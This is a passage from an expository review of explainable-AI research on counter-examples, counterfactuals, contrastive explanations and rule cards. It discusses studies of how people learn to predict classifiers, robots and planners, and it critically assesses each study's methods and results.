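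Dodge would prefer explanations that locate the decision boundary, such as the statement that a defendant with seven to ten prior convictions would have been "predicted as likely to reoffend". Nearest neighbours and prototypes tend to neglect the boundary, but other cases can show it, as 6 and 7 do exactly for a learner who knows that there is a cut-off. Gates and colleagues tried something similar with their pub-goers by adding the most similar case with the opposite outcome. They expected this to help people see how far the first case applied, but people rated the explanation lower. They suggest that experts in a more complicated field might make better use of such a pair. None of their participants had to predict the system's next answer, so the pair may still have taught them more about where the boundary lay.

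## Counter-examples: cases that contradict what a user believes

A counter-example contrasts what the model does with what somebody expected it to do, whereas Gates and colleagues' pair contrasts two inputs, a past case and the most similar one with the opposite outcome. People use "counter-example" loosely for several kinds of contrary case, which teach different things.

### Four kinds of contrary case

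A counter-example contradicts a rule that the user believes the model follows, and it can be a case the model gets right. If a user believes that the classifier calls every open zero a six, an open zero that it labels correctly is a counter-example for that user.

A record of a model error compares the output with the truth, regardless of what the user believes. The digits in a classifier's error log are counter-examples for a user who expected the classifier to get them right. A user who already knows that it misreads open zeros will learn little from those in the log.

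A counterfactual is an altered input rather than an actual case. To make one from the open zero, someone fills in the gap, changing as few pixels as possible, until the classifier outputs "zero". The altered image shows one way to change the output for that image, but it may not contradict anything the user believes. The formal counterpart of a counterfactual is the minimal change set, which lists the features that have to change.

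An *erroneous example* shows a mistake that a learner is likely to make, for the learner to correct. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a classroom study of this method by McLaren and colleagues. Some pupils think that a decimal with more digits must be larger, so that 0.34 is more than 0.9. The researchers gave pupils word problems with wrong answers based on such misconceptions, and these pupils did better on a delayed test than pupils who had solved the problems themselves. For the digit classifier, an erroneous example would show an imaginary user predicting "zero" for an open zero that the classifier calls a six. This differs from an error log, which lists the classifier's mistakes rather than the user's.

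### Why one counter-example can outweigh many confirming cases

Suppose a user is 90% sure that the classifier reads zeros as people do, and takes this to mean that it gets 95% of zeros right, whether they are closed or open. The only alternative the user considers is a poorer classifier, which reads 60% of closed zeros correctly and misreads 78% of open ones as sixes. If B is the user's belief and R is the rival view, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the belief after one case:

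P(B | case) = P(case | B) · P(B) / [P(case | B) · P(B) + P(case | R) · P(R)]

If the user sees a closed zero that the classifier reads correctly, the false belief becomes slightly stronger:

(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1) = 0.855 / 0.915 ≈ 93%

If the user instead sees an open zero that the classifier misreads as a six, the belief loses more than half its strength:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.123 ≈ 37%

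The second calculation is biased in favour of the belief, because it assumes that every error in the 5% error rate is an output of "six". The fall would be steeper if those errors were spread over all the wrong digits.

How much a case changes the user's belief depends on how differently the two views predict it. The misread open zero is almost 16 times as likely under the rival view as under the user's belief, while the closed zero is only 1.6 times as likely under the user's belief as under the rival view. If the classifier were also 95% accurate on closed zeros under the rival view, closed zeros would not change the belief at all, however many the user saw.

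A long-standing user may need more counter-examples than a newcomer, because earlier experience can strengthen a misconception. With the original figures, ten correctly read closed zeros would raise confidence in the belief from 90% to 99.9%. One misread open zero would then lower it only to 98%, and it would take three to bring it below 50%. Showing people the system's normal behaviour first, which Hoffman and colleagues' work supports, can therefore make a misconception harder to correct if the normal cases also seem to confirm it.

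### How people keep the belief anyway

The calculation assumes that the user takes the case at face value and already has a rival view in mind. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) identifies seven ways that scientists and science students respond to data that contradict their theories. They may ignore the data, reject them, decide that the theory was never meant to cover them, put off dealing with them, reinterpret them to fit the theory, make a minor change to the theory, or change the theory itself. A user who sees the misread open zero could call it a fluke, say that such a badly written digit isn't really a zero, or treat it as an exception and go on believing that the classifier reads all other digits as people do.

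In one example, a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights from the same height to refute the belief that heavy things fall faster. The blocks seemed to land together. Two pupils reasoned that the blocks had fallen at different speeds but that the difference was too small to see, and others insisted that the blocks must weigh the same. In another example, 45% of a group of chemistry undergraduates decided that their own correct measurements were wrong because the results contradicted their beliefs.

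Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the list and added an eighth response. Research Outreach describes a later synthesis by Potvin that has 11. One of these is "belief decrease", where learners keep their idea but hold it with less conviction, as the user does in the calculation above.

People can dismiss counter-examples as flukes too often, although doing so is sometimes reasonable because every classifier makes some odd errors. Chinn and Brewer describe experiments in which Gorman asked people to discover a rule and told them that data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. Participants often rejected the contradictory data, apparently assuming that it was the faulty 20%.

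Even a user who allows properly for flukes will learn less from each case. Suppose our user thinks there is a one in five chance that somebody wrongly recorded the label as "six", whatever the classifier did. The misread open zero lowers the belief from 90% to 72%, instead of to 37%. A second one lowers it to 43% and a third to 18%, if the user treats the possible recording errors as independent. This is a reason to show several counter-examples of the same kind, because it is hard to believe that several misread open zeros are all flukes.

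More counter-examples may not be enough by themselves. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo asked 275 people to work out from five examples how a university ranked students from different classes. The university ranked students by how far they scored above their class average, relative to how much scores in that class varied. A student with 85% in a class that averaged 79%, where scores typically differed from the average by 8 points, would rank below a student with 69% in a class that averaged 65%, where scores typically differed by 3. Most people find it more natural to rank by raw score or distance from the average. Some participants saw one example that contradicted these intuitive methods, and others saw four.

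Half the participants had to explain each ranking, and the rest wrote down their thoughts. Those who explained improved more after seeing four contrary examples than after seeing one, but the number made no significant difference for the rest. With only one contrary example, explaining gave no significant benefit, and those who explained did slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who have to explain a single anomaly may explain it away. When teaching users about open zeros, it might therefore be better to show several and ask what could account for all of them.

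Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, describe a more extreme case involving an AI system. They told participants about an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In one experiment, they reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could put a person over the limit. Participants saw 16 of these cases and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new ones. Their predictions matched the app only 42% of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50%. Participants rated the explanations as unhelpful, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they still made predictions as if the app worked normally.

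People learned little from 16 cases of any sort, which partly explains the result. Other participants saw the same cases presented as judgements about the safety of chemicals, where they had no beliefs to overcome, and they matched the app 52% of the time. The people who knew about alcohol did worse but were more confident in their predictions.

Nobody told the participants that the app's decisions were reversed. Chinn and Brewer explain that science teachers who use contrary data want students to become dissatisfied with their theory and then adopt another one that accounts for the data. A contrary case can create the dissatisfaction, but it doesn't supply the other theory. A *refutation text* does both by stating the common belief, saying that it is wrong and giving the correct account. For the digit classifier, it might read: "You may expect an open zero to come out as 'zero', because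 you would read it that way. The classifier often outputs 'six' when the loop has a gap." This gives the user the rival view that was assumed in the Bayesian calculation.

### Finding counter-examples

Users may not find counter-examples on their own. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn note that in earlier experiments, such as Wason's in 1960, people seemed to look for evidence that confirmed their hypotheses and ignore anomalies, although historical case studies of scientists gave more mixed results. A user who believes that the classifier reads as people do has no particular reason to test it on an open zero.

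Someone who wants to find counter-examples needs two predictions for each input: the model's output f(x), and the output u(x) that the user expects. The counter-examples are the inputs for which

u(x) ≠ f(x)

If the user expects the classifier to judge images as a person would, u(x) is the digit a person would read, and MNIST includes a correct label for every image. The classifier's error log can then serve as a list of candidate counter-examples. But the user may learn nothing about future cases from a single strange image, so a group of errors with something in common, such as the open zeros, is a better choice.

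For other misconceptions, the teacher has to find out what users expect. One way is to ask people to predict the model's outputs and collect their wrong answers. Another is to simulate the learner, as in the robot-teaching method that Narayan builds on. The robot chooses its route by weighing costs and rewards, such as the cost of each step and of driving through mud, and the learner has to infer the weights from demonstrations. A program keeps a large collection of possible beliefs about the weights. If the robot drives around the mud when the learner expected it to go straight through, the demonstration implies that

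w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and each μ adds up how much of each feature (steps, mud and so on) a route involves, with later steps counting for less. The inequality requires the robot's route to be at least as good, by the robot's own weights, as the one the learner expected. The program then gives less weight to beliefs that violate it, and chooses further demonstrations to correct the mistakes the remaining beliefs would produce.

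### Teaching a robot's behaviour with erroneous examples

Narayan tested whether erroneous examples would improve this kind of teaching. The 39 participants learned how two simulated robots move around a grid. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and avoid mud, and could pass through recharging stations. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of them. Everyone watched the same demonstrations, took short tests in between, and saw the right route next to their own whenever they made a mistake.

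The groups differed only in the tests. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's route, and the 13 in the self-explanation group also explained their prediction. The 12 in the third group saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. The incorrect routes came from an earlier study with the same lessons, in which many participants had made the same mistakes. One common mistake was to send the taxi through mud, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two extra steps. All participants took a final test straight away, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later to take another.

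Narayan had six hypotheses about the group with erroneous examples, and the results supported none of them:

| Hypothesis about the erroneous-example group | Differences between the three groups |
|---|---|
| Most correct routes on the final tests | Immediate: F = 0.65, p = .528; delayed: F = 0.136, p = .873 |
| Least costly mistakes on the final tests | Immediate: F = 0.367, p = .695; delayed: F = 0.076, p = .927 |
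| Best change in correct routes between the two tests | F = 0.539, p = .590 |
| Best change in the cost of mistakes between the two tests | F = 1.533, p = .234 |
| Highest ratings of improved understanding | F(1,39) = 1.434, p = .252 |
| Highest ratings of mental effort | F = 1.076, p = .352 |

The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest better retention. On average, the control group gave fewer correct routes on the second test than on the first, and the other two groups gave more, but differences this size could easily arise by chance with so few people. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 participants per group, and perhaps 40. The study therefore gives no good evidence that erroneous examples help people understand a robot, and it was too small to show that they don't.

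Narayan had expected people to find the common mistakes informative, but suggests that the examples may have contradicted their beliefs and confused them, leaving them feeling they understood less. In a pilot, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already thought. If people rate their understanding this way, the ratings are a poor way to judge any counter-example, because people who lose a false belief will feel they understand less. The choice of mistakes may also have caused some of the confusion, because a participant who had never thought of driving through the mud had to study someone else's error.

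### Making counterfactuals

A counterfactual is narrower than a counter-example. It describes how an input would have to differ for the model's output to change. One way to explore this is to look for actual cases on either side of the decision. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) does this with the influence scores described earlier. It divides influential training examples into four groups, according to whether an example supports or opposes the model's output and whether it has the same label as that output. From each group, it picks a varied set of examples that have a strong influence and resemble the input.

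In one case, a classifier labelled a picture of a fish "dog". The dog pictures that supported this output all had people in them, while the fish pictures that supported it by contrast had none. This suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs, and Nematov and colleagues found that it had also misclassified other pictures of fish with people. In another test, they planted a rule in a spam filter's training data by adding 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. When AIDE explained the filter's outputs on French messages, 99% of the supporting examples followed the rule and 90% of the opposing ones broke it.

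The rule-breaking messages are counter-examples to a belief about how people labelled the data. They don't show what the filter does with a French message, so a user could see all of them and still have no counter-example to a belief about the filter. Most of the 33 participants in the user study said the explanations helped, and all of them agreed that the contrasts did. But they didn't have to predict any outputs, and the study didn't compare the explanations with another method.

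Most counterfactual methods alter the input instead of looking for a real one. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the standard approach, which searches for the altered image I′ that minimises

(b_t(I′) − p_t)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

The first term is small when b_t(I′), the probability that the classifier gives to the desired label, is close to a target p_t. The second term adds up the changes to the pixels of the original image I, and λ sets how much these changes count. The search may find a few pixels that change the label without visibly changing the digit. This would be true of the classifier, but it would not help a user predict how the classifier will label the next open zero.

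Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified digits and drawings. People made larger and more meaningful changes than minimal edits, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other category. An algorithm that copied this approach might leave a user's mistaken belief uncorrected, because the edits reflect what people think a member of that category should look like. For example, a person will naturally close the gap in an open zero. If the classifier was responding to the thickness of the stroke, the closed zero would hide the reason for the error, even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

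With text, even a small edit can be easy to read. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that uses a large language model to edit a text until another model changes its label. For example, if a classifier labels a film review "negative", the language model rewrites the review and the classifier labels the new version. If the new label is "positive", the program stops. Otherwise, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most affected the label, or a written criticism of the last attempt.

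The loop changes the label much more often than a single attempt. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news stories to change their topic label, one attempt with a simple prompt worked 42% of the time, compared with 90% for iFlip with written criticism. iFlip's edited stories were also less like the originals, with an average similarity of 0.53 instead of 0.71. The content of the feedback may matter less than the checking and retrying. With the smaller OLMo2-7B, the loop changed the topic label of 74% of news stories without feedback, 80% with the most important words as feedback, and 79% with randomly chosen words.

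Three people gave iFlip's counterfactuals an average satisfaction rating of 5.1 out of 6, compared with 2.7 and 2.9 for two other methods. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the counterfactuals helped anyone predict the classifier's output. A successful edit shows that the changes were enough to alter the label, but if the language model has rewritten half the text, the reader can't tell which changes mattered.

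### What people learn from counterfactuals

Few of the methods have been tested with users. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 31% included some kind of user evaluation and only 7% compared different methods.

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports one of the better tests, which used an earlier version of the drink-driving app. The 127 participants predicted the app's decisions on 40 people and learned the right answer after each prediction. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that a man who was over the limit after four units of alcohol would have been under it after three. Another saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted 40 more decisions without help.

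Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The counterfactuals had a larger effect on opinions. People who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied and trusted the app more than people who saw causal explanations, although they were not significantly more accurate.

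The type of feature also mattered. Between the first round and the second, all three groups got better at judging the effects of gender and of a full or empty stomach, but not those of weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. A counterfactual such as "If she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75 kg" gives people only one point on a scale, and they still have to work out where the limit lies for everybody else. They don't have to work out a limit when a feature has only two values. Warren and colleagues note that current algorithms for making counterfactuals don't favour two-valued features.

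Celar and Byrne asked people to rate each explanation as they read it, which should have made them pay attention. When the app worked correctly, 177 participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive, or whether they would handle a chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations, although counterfactuals did better on only eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations did better on six. People seemed to benefit most from whichever explanation mentioned the bad outcome, which was the counterfactual for somebody under the limit ("would have been over the limit if...") and the causal explanation for somebody over it.

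In these experiments, the app behaved much as people would expect from what they know about alcohol, so there was no large misconception to correct. The app with reversed decisions came closer to testing whether explanations can correct one, and participants who saw counterfactuals predicted its decisions no better than those who saw causal explanations.

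## Distinguishing features: why this output rather than that one

A user who sees several misread open zeros still has to notice the gap, and could settle on slanted handwriting instead. Someone who knows what the user expected can simply name the property that made the difference. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird "magpie", and the user expected "crow". The classifier works by adding up points for each label:

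| Feature | Points for "magpie" | Points for "crow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| White patch | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A feature attribution for "magpie" would rank the wings first because they contribute the most points. But they contribute just as many to "crow", so they don't explain why the classifier chose "magpie" over "crow". The three-point gap comes entirely from the white patch, which the attribution ranks level with the beak. A user who believes that the classifier uses only shape could read this ranking and keep that belief. The explanation "it chose 'magpie' rather than 'crow' because of the white patch" contradicts it.

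In the question "why magpie rather than crow?", "crow" is the *foil*, the alternative output the asker has in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers such a question by citing only what makes the difference between the two outputs, so a different foil may need a different answer. If "pigeon" scored 1 for the wings, 2 for the beak and 2 for the white patch, the wings, not the patch, would account for the whole gap between "magpie" and "pigeon".

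### Lewis and Lipton on "rather than"

Philosophical work on such questions predates XAI. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis (1986) held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning all the causes that led up to it. Nobody could recount the whole history, so people use "rather than" to indicate which part they want: something in the actual history that would not have been in the history of the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. Similarly, the bird's white patch helps explain why the model gave one output rather than the other, while its wings would have been consistent with both.

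Lipton objected in *Making a Difference* that this test is too permissive. Suppose that Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would have been a cause of his going to Monash but would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton makes his own proposal, the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must point to a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's not happening. For example, Monash's invitation to Lewis explains why he chose Monash rather than Oxford if Oxford did not invite him. If Oxford did, its invitation is a counterpart, so Monash's does not explain the choice.

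The condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and answers that only Smith had untreated syphilis. The same reasoning applies to two photographs: the classifier labelled one "magpie" and the other "crow" because only the first bird has a white patch. The condition is harder to apply to a single photograph, because there is no second bird without a patch. Lipton admitted that he had no full analysis of such cases. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, although there is only one thermometer. For the bird classifier, the table of points avoids the problem by recording how the same patch affects both labels.

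Lipton also explained why a specific foil is useful. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of causes will include many that the car needs in order to run, and an owner who removed one of those might only disable the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault. The foil excludes whatever the two situations have in common, even if the person asking doesn't know what that is. For example, a user who asks "why not crow?" doesn't have to know that the wings count equally for both birds.

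Some contrastive questions have no answer. Lewis argued that we can explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but can't explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because the history would have been the same either way. This applies to language models that choose each word partly at random. We can explain why two words were both likely, but if the random draw chose between them, no feature of the prompt explains why the model produced one rather than the other.

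### Ruben's objection and Miller's case

In 1987, the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben argued that contrastive questions need no special kind of explanation. On his account, "P rather than Q" means that P happened and prevented Q, and ordinary causal explanation can explain both parts. The bird classifier gives only the label with the most points, so explaining why "magpie" scored 7 and "crow" scored 4 fully explains why it answered "magpie" rather than "crow".

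Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. His preference for contemporary plays explained why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. If explaining the contrast included explaining the plain fact, it could never be easier than explaining the plain fact alone. Similarly, the white patch explains why "magpie" scored higher than "crow", but not why "magpie" scored as many as 7 points or why it scored higher than every other label.

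A defender of Ruben's general view can accept this by treating a contrastive explanation as part of the full one. We assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays, and cite only the causes of his choosing one over the other. The disagreement is then about which form of explanation is more basic, which doesn't affect what a user should be told about the magpie. A full causal account of a neural network's output would be far too long to read, and a foil gives a good reason to omit most of it.

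Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought these ideas into XAI with a 2019 review of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. He argued that people who ask "why P?" generally mean "why P rather than Q?", because they expected Q and P surprised them. Q, the foil, therefore reveals something about the asker's mental model, and it also shortens the answer.

A foil doesn't always show exactly what the asker has misunderstood. Someone who asks "why not crow?" may have overlooked the white patch in the photograph, or may have seen it and thought the classifier ignored such markings. Only the second person misunderstands the classifier, though the same answer would help both. People also often leave the foil unstated, so an explanation system has to ask for it or predict it.

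### Predicting the user's wrong answer

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts the foil. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who isn't very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. Without help, participants chose the best exercise only about 30% of the time.

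The system gives each exercise y a score for each person x:

score(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of numbers describing how well the exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights for these considerations. The researchers estimated one set of weights, wₑ, from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, and another, wₕ, from 100 choices made by 20 laypeople. The AI's suggestion, when it is right, is the exercise that scores highest with the expert's weights. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scores highest with the laypeople's weights. For Natalie, the suggestion is pilates and the foil is resistance training.

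The next step finds the differences that matter to the expert:

Δ = wₑ ∘ g(x, suggestion) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The subtraction is the same as in the magpie table. Positive entries in Δ show where the suggestion is better, and negative entries show where the foil is better. Lipton had left open how to explain a contrast when some differences favor one option and some favor the other. This system reports both kinds of difference.

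Finally, a language model, GPT-4, turns the result into prose. It is instructed to acknowledge the foil's advantages first, and then list only the points on which the suggestion is better. It also adds facts that link these points to the person, such as that cardio helps with weight loss. Natalie's explanation begins by acknowledging that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, and then explains that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and often done indoors in groups.

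The researchers tested the system on 628 people. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with AI support, except for a control group that had none, and then five more without help. The final five measured unaided performance, adjusted for scores on the first five. The four groups with AI support saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which were right on 10 of the 14 questions, and each group got a different kind of explanation. One group saw only the reasons for the suggestion. A second saw the suggestion contrasted with the predicted foil, and a third saw it contrasted with a random exercise. People in the fourth group answered first and then saw the suggestion contrasted with their own answer.

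| Support during the 14 questions | Unaided score afterwards | Effect size compared with no AI (d) | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| Reasons for the suggestion only | 39% | 0.30 | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 0.47 | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 | 58% |

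People who saw the predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than people who saw only the reasons for the suggestion (d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). The gap was eight percentage points, less than half a question on a five-question test, but the practice was short. The group that saw only reasons did not do significantly better than the control group after correction for multiple comparisons.

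The extra learning did not reduce accuracy during the 14 questions. People given the predicted foil were right 56% of the time and people given only reasons 58%, which is not a significant difference. The control group was right 31% of the time, but anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 71%.

The contrasts also did not help people notice the AI's mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, people with AI support chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for the control group on the same questions. The design made these errors hard to catch. For each wrong suggestion, the researchers used the mistake that their model of laypeople predicted was most likely and contrasted it with a less popular wrong answer, so the explanation supported a common misconception by comparing it with a worse answer.

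The experiment gives less support to the idea that the foil has to match the user's misconception. People who saw the predicted foil learned more on average than people who saw a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, whereas a random medical treatment would often be an absurd comparison. Their prediction was also the same for everyone, although people's choices varied a lot, so a personal prediction might have worked better. But the participant's own answer, which should be an ideal foil, did not lead to more learning than the predicted one. People who saw their own answer as the foil also felt less competent and less free in their choices, perhaps because the AI seemed to be correcting them. Part of the benefit of contrastive explanations may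 come from comparing any two plausible options, or from having less to read.

A wrong foil can also mislead users. When people rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if they had seen it, and this happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. The screen presented both as what many people would choose, so a user who had never considered boxing for Natalie might start to consider it.

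The misconceptions in this study were about exercise, not the AI. But the expert's weights produced both the right answers and the AI's correct suggestions, so the people who improved had in effect learned to predict that scoring system better. They had not learned when the simulated AI would depart from it. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed which explanations worked. The study measured skill only immediately after the practice, so whether the improvement lasted is unknown.

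### Other ways to find the difference

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an explanation should cover what is absent from an input as well as what is present. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because the patient has a cough and a fever but no chills. The method looks for a *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to get the same label, and a *pertinent negative*, a minimal addition that would change the label. If a classifier labels a zero with a gap in its outline as a six, the pertinent positive might be most of the curve, and the pertinent negative might be a few dark pixels in the gap. The explanation would be that the classifier chose "six" because the curve is there and those pixels are not.

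A pertinent negative resembles a counterfactual, except that the method may only add to the input. It can reveal something that a heat map over the existing ink would miss. But unless someone specifies the foil (the alternative label to compare against), the search returns whichever label is easiest to reach, and the user may have had a different one in mind. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, the AI's second choice matched the predicted human choice only 63% of the time.

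Another approach pairs an exemplar with its distinguishing feature, for example by highlighting part of a picture. This reduces the ambiguity of a sample such as Wittgenstein's green one. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents algorithms that find important regions in the image being explained and connect them to regions in similar training images. The user sees the matching regions marked, which shows where the images are alike.

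They tested this with 163 people and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The highlights brought people's sense of whether an ambiguous label was correct closer to what was appropriate, while the same cases without highlights did not. This is a better result than in the same group's digit experiments, where plain neighbours mainly made errors look slightly less wrong. However, people were judging labels they had already seen, which is different from predicting the next one. A highlight can also be ambiguous, because a box around a magpie's wing could refer to the wing's shape or to the white patch on it.

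Some systems use language models to describe how two sets of inputs differ, which suits a user who wants to know about a class of cases rather than a single output. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did this for text, and Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did it for images in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. The image system captions a sample of images from each set, and a language model proposes differences between the sets from the captions. Another model then scores how well each proposed description fits the individual images, and the system ranks the descriptions by how well these scores separate the two sets.

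Given all the zeros that the digit classifier labels as sixes and the zeros it labels correctly, such a system should rank a description like "the loop has a gap" highly. The second-stage check matters because a language model can easily propose a plausible-sounding difference that holds for only a few images. Passing the check still doesn't prove that the classifier uses the property. If most of the magpie photographs show a lawn, "a bird on grass" will separate them from the crows, even if the classifier uses only the white patch. To find out, someone has to change the property and see whether the label changes.

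The same approach can describe how two models differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) compares two language models' answers to the same prompts. It proposes traits that might distinguish them, such as a friendlier tone, and then uses several language models as judges to measure how consistently each trait does so. In a comparison with GPT-4, Llama 3 70B was found to be friendlier and funnier, among other differences. A statistical model using the judges' scores for such traits identified which of the two had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time. These figures show that the traits carry information about the models, but not that reading the list helps a person predict either model's answers.

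### How people explain differences between plans

Most of these methods assume a particular form of explanation and then compute it. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at the explanations people give. It studied automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A user who dislikes the plan may ask why it doesn't do something else. The program can add the user's request as a constraint and make a new plan, but the new plan typically takes longer or turns out to be impossible, and the user then needs to know why.

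In one of their problems, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot straight to the butcher. With a refrigerated truck, the best route visits the grocer first and takes 25 minutes. If the user insists on an unrefrigerated truck, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to visit the butcher first, and the route takes 35 minutes.

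The researchers look for the cause by removing a condition from the problem and planning again, which they call making an *abstraction*. They measure how much of the difference an abstraction α removes:

Conv(α) = 1 − (difference between the plans after removing α) / (original difference)

If meat never spoiled, the driver could take the 25-minute route in either truck. The 10-minute difference would fall to zero, which gives a score of 1, so spoilage fully explains it. A second measure records how much the abstraction changes the time the user's original plan takes. Here it is zero, because the refrigerated truck was already taking the best route. Removing every delivery would also make the two plans equal, but it would explain nothing, and the second measure shows this.

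Twenty people answered two questions about each of four problems, giving 160 written explanations. The researchers classified 123 as causal and 37 as merely descriptive, such as the remark that one plan had more steps. They matched 94% of the explanations to at least one abstraction. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any reason for a difference will mention some condition of the problem, and because the researchers tested it against a baseline of 50%. The questions also supplied the contrast, so the study doesn't show that people would think of one themselves.

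The explanations contained 265 abstractions, of which 60% removed the whole difference between the plans. About four-fifths of those also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Krarup and colleagues had expected people to give a single cause, but fewer than half of the explanations that contained an abstraction had only one. Participants drew much of the content from comparing the two plans, or from comparing a plan with one they had not been shown.

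People also cited conditions that made no difference in 48 of the 265 abstractions. Many of these came from a question about a satellite that had to photograph planets and stars. Participants blamed the extra time on switching on and calibrating a second instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing other things. Their explanation is natural, but it wrongly implies that a quicker instrument would shorten the plan.

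A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), uses the findings to help a program search for explanations like the ones people give. The program can avoid repeating people's mistakes because it can remove the calibration time, plan again, and find that the difference remains.

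## Tutorials that combine a stated rule, cases and practice

The contrast between "magpie" and "crow" explains a single output, but a user who wants to anticipate a classifier's errors needs to know about a whole class of inputs. Someone who has already spotted the pattern in those inputs can teach it through a Cognitive Tutorial, such as a walkthrough, troubleshooting exercise or cheat sheet. Linja developed a variant, *Explicit Rule Learning*, in which people read a card about one rule and then practise applying it.

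### The rule card

A rule card is a single page with an if-then rule in plain words, a possible reason for the rule, how often it holds, and pictures of cases where it does and does not apply. The following material went into the card for the unclosed zero:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | If the writer leaves the circle of a 0 open, the classifier often labels it "6" |
| Possible reason | An open circle looks more like the 6s in the training data than like the 0s |
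| How often it holds | 78 of 100 open zeros came out as "6"; 60 of 100 closed zeros came out as "0" |
| Cases | Pictures of zeros that follow the rule and of zeros that don't |

Linja found the rules by looking through correctly and wrongly labelled digits for features associated with the errors, then checking 100 digits with each feature and 100 without it. The two patterns with the highest rates for each kind of digit became cards, eight in all. Another card warned that the classifier often labels a 4 with a closed top as "9".

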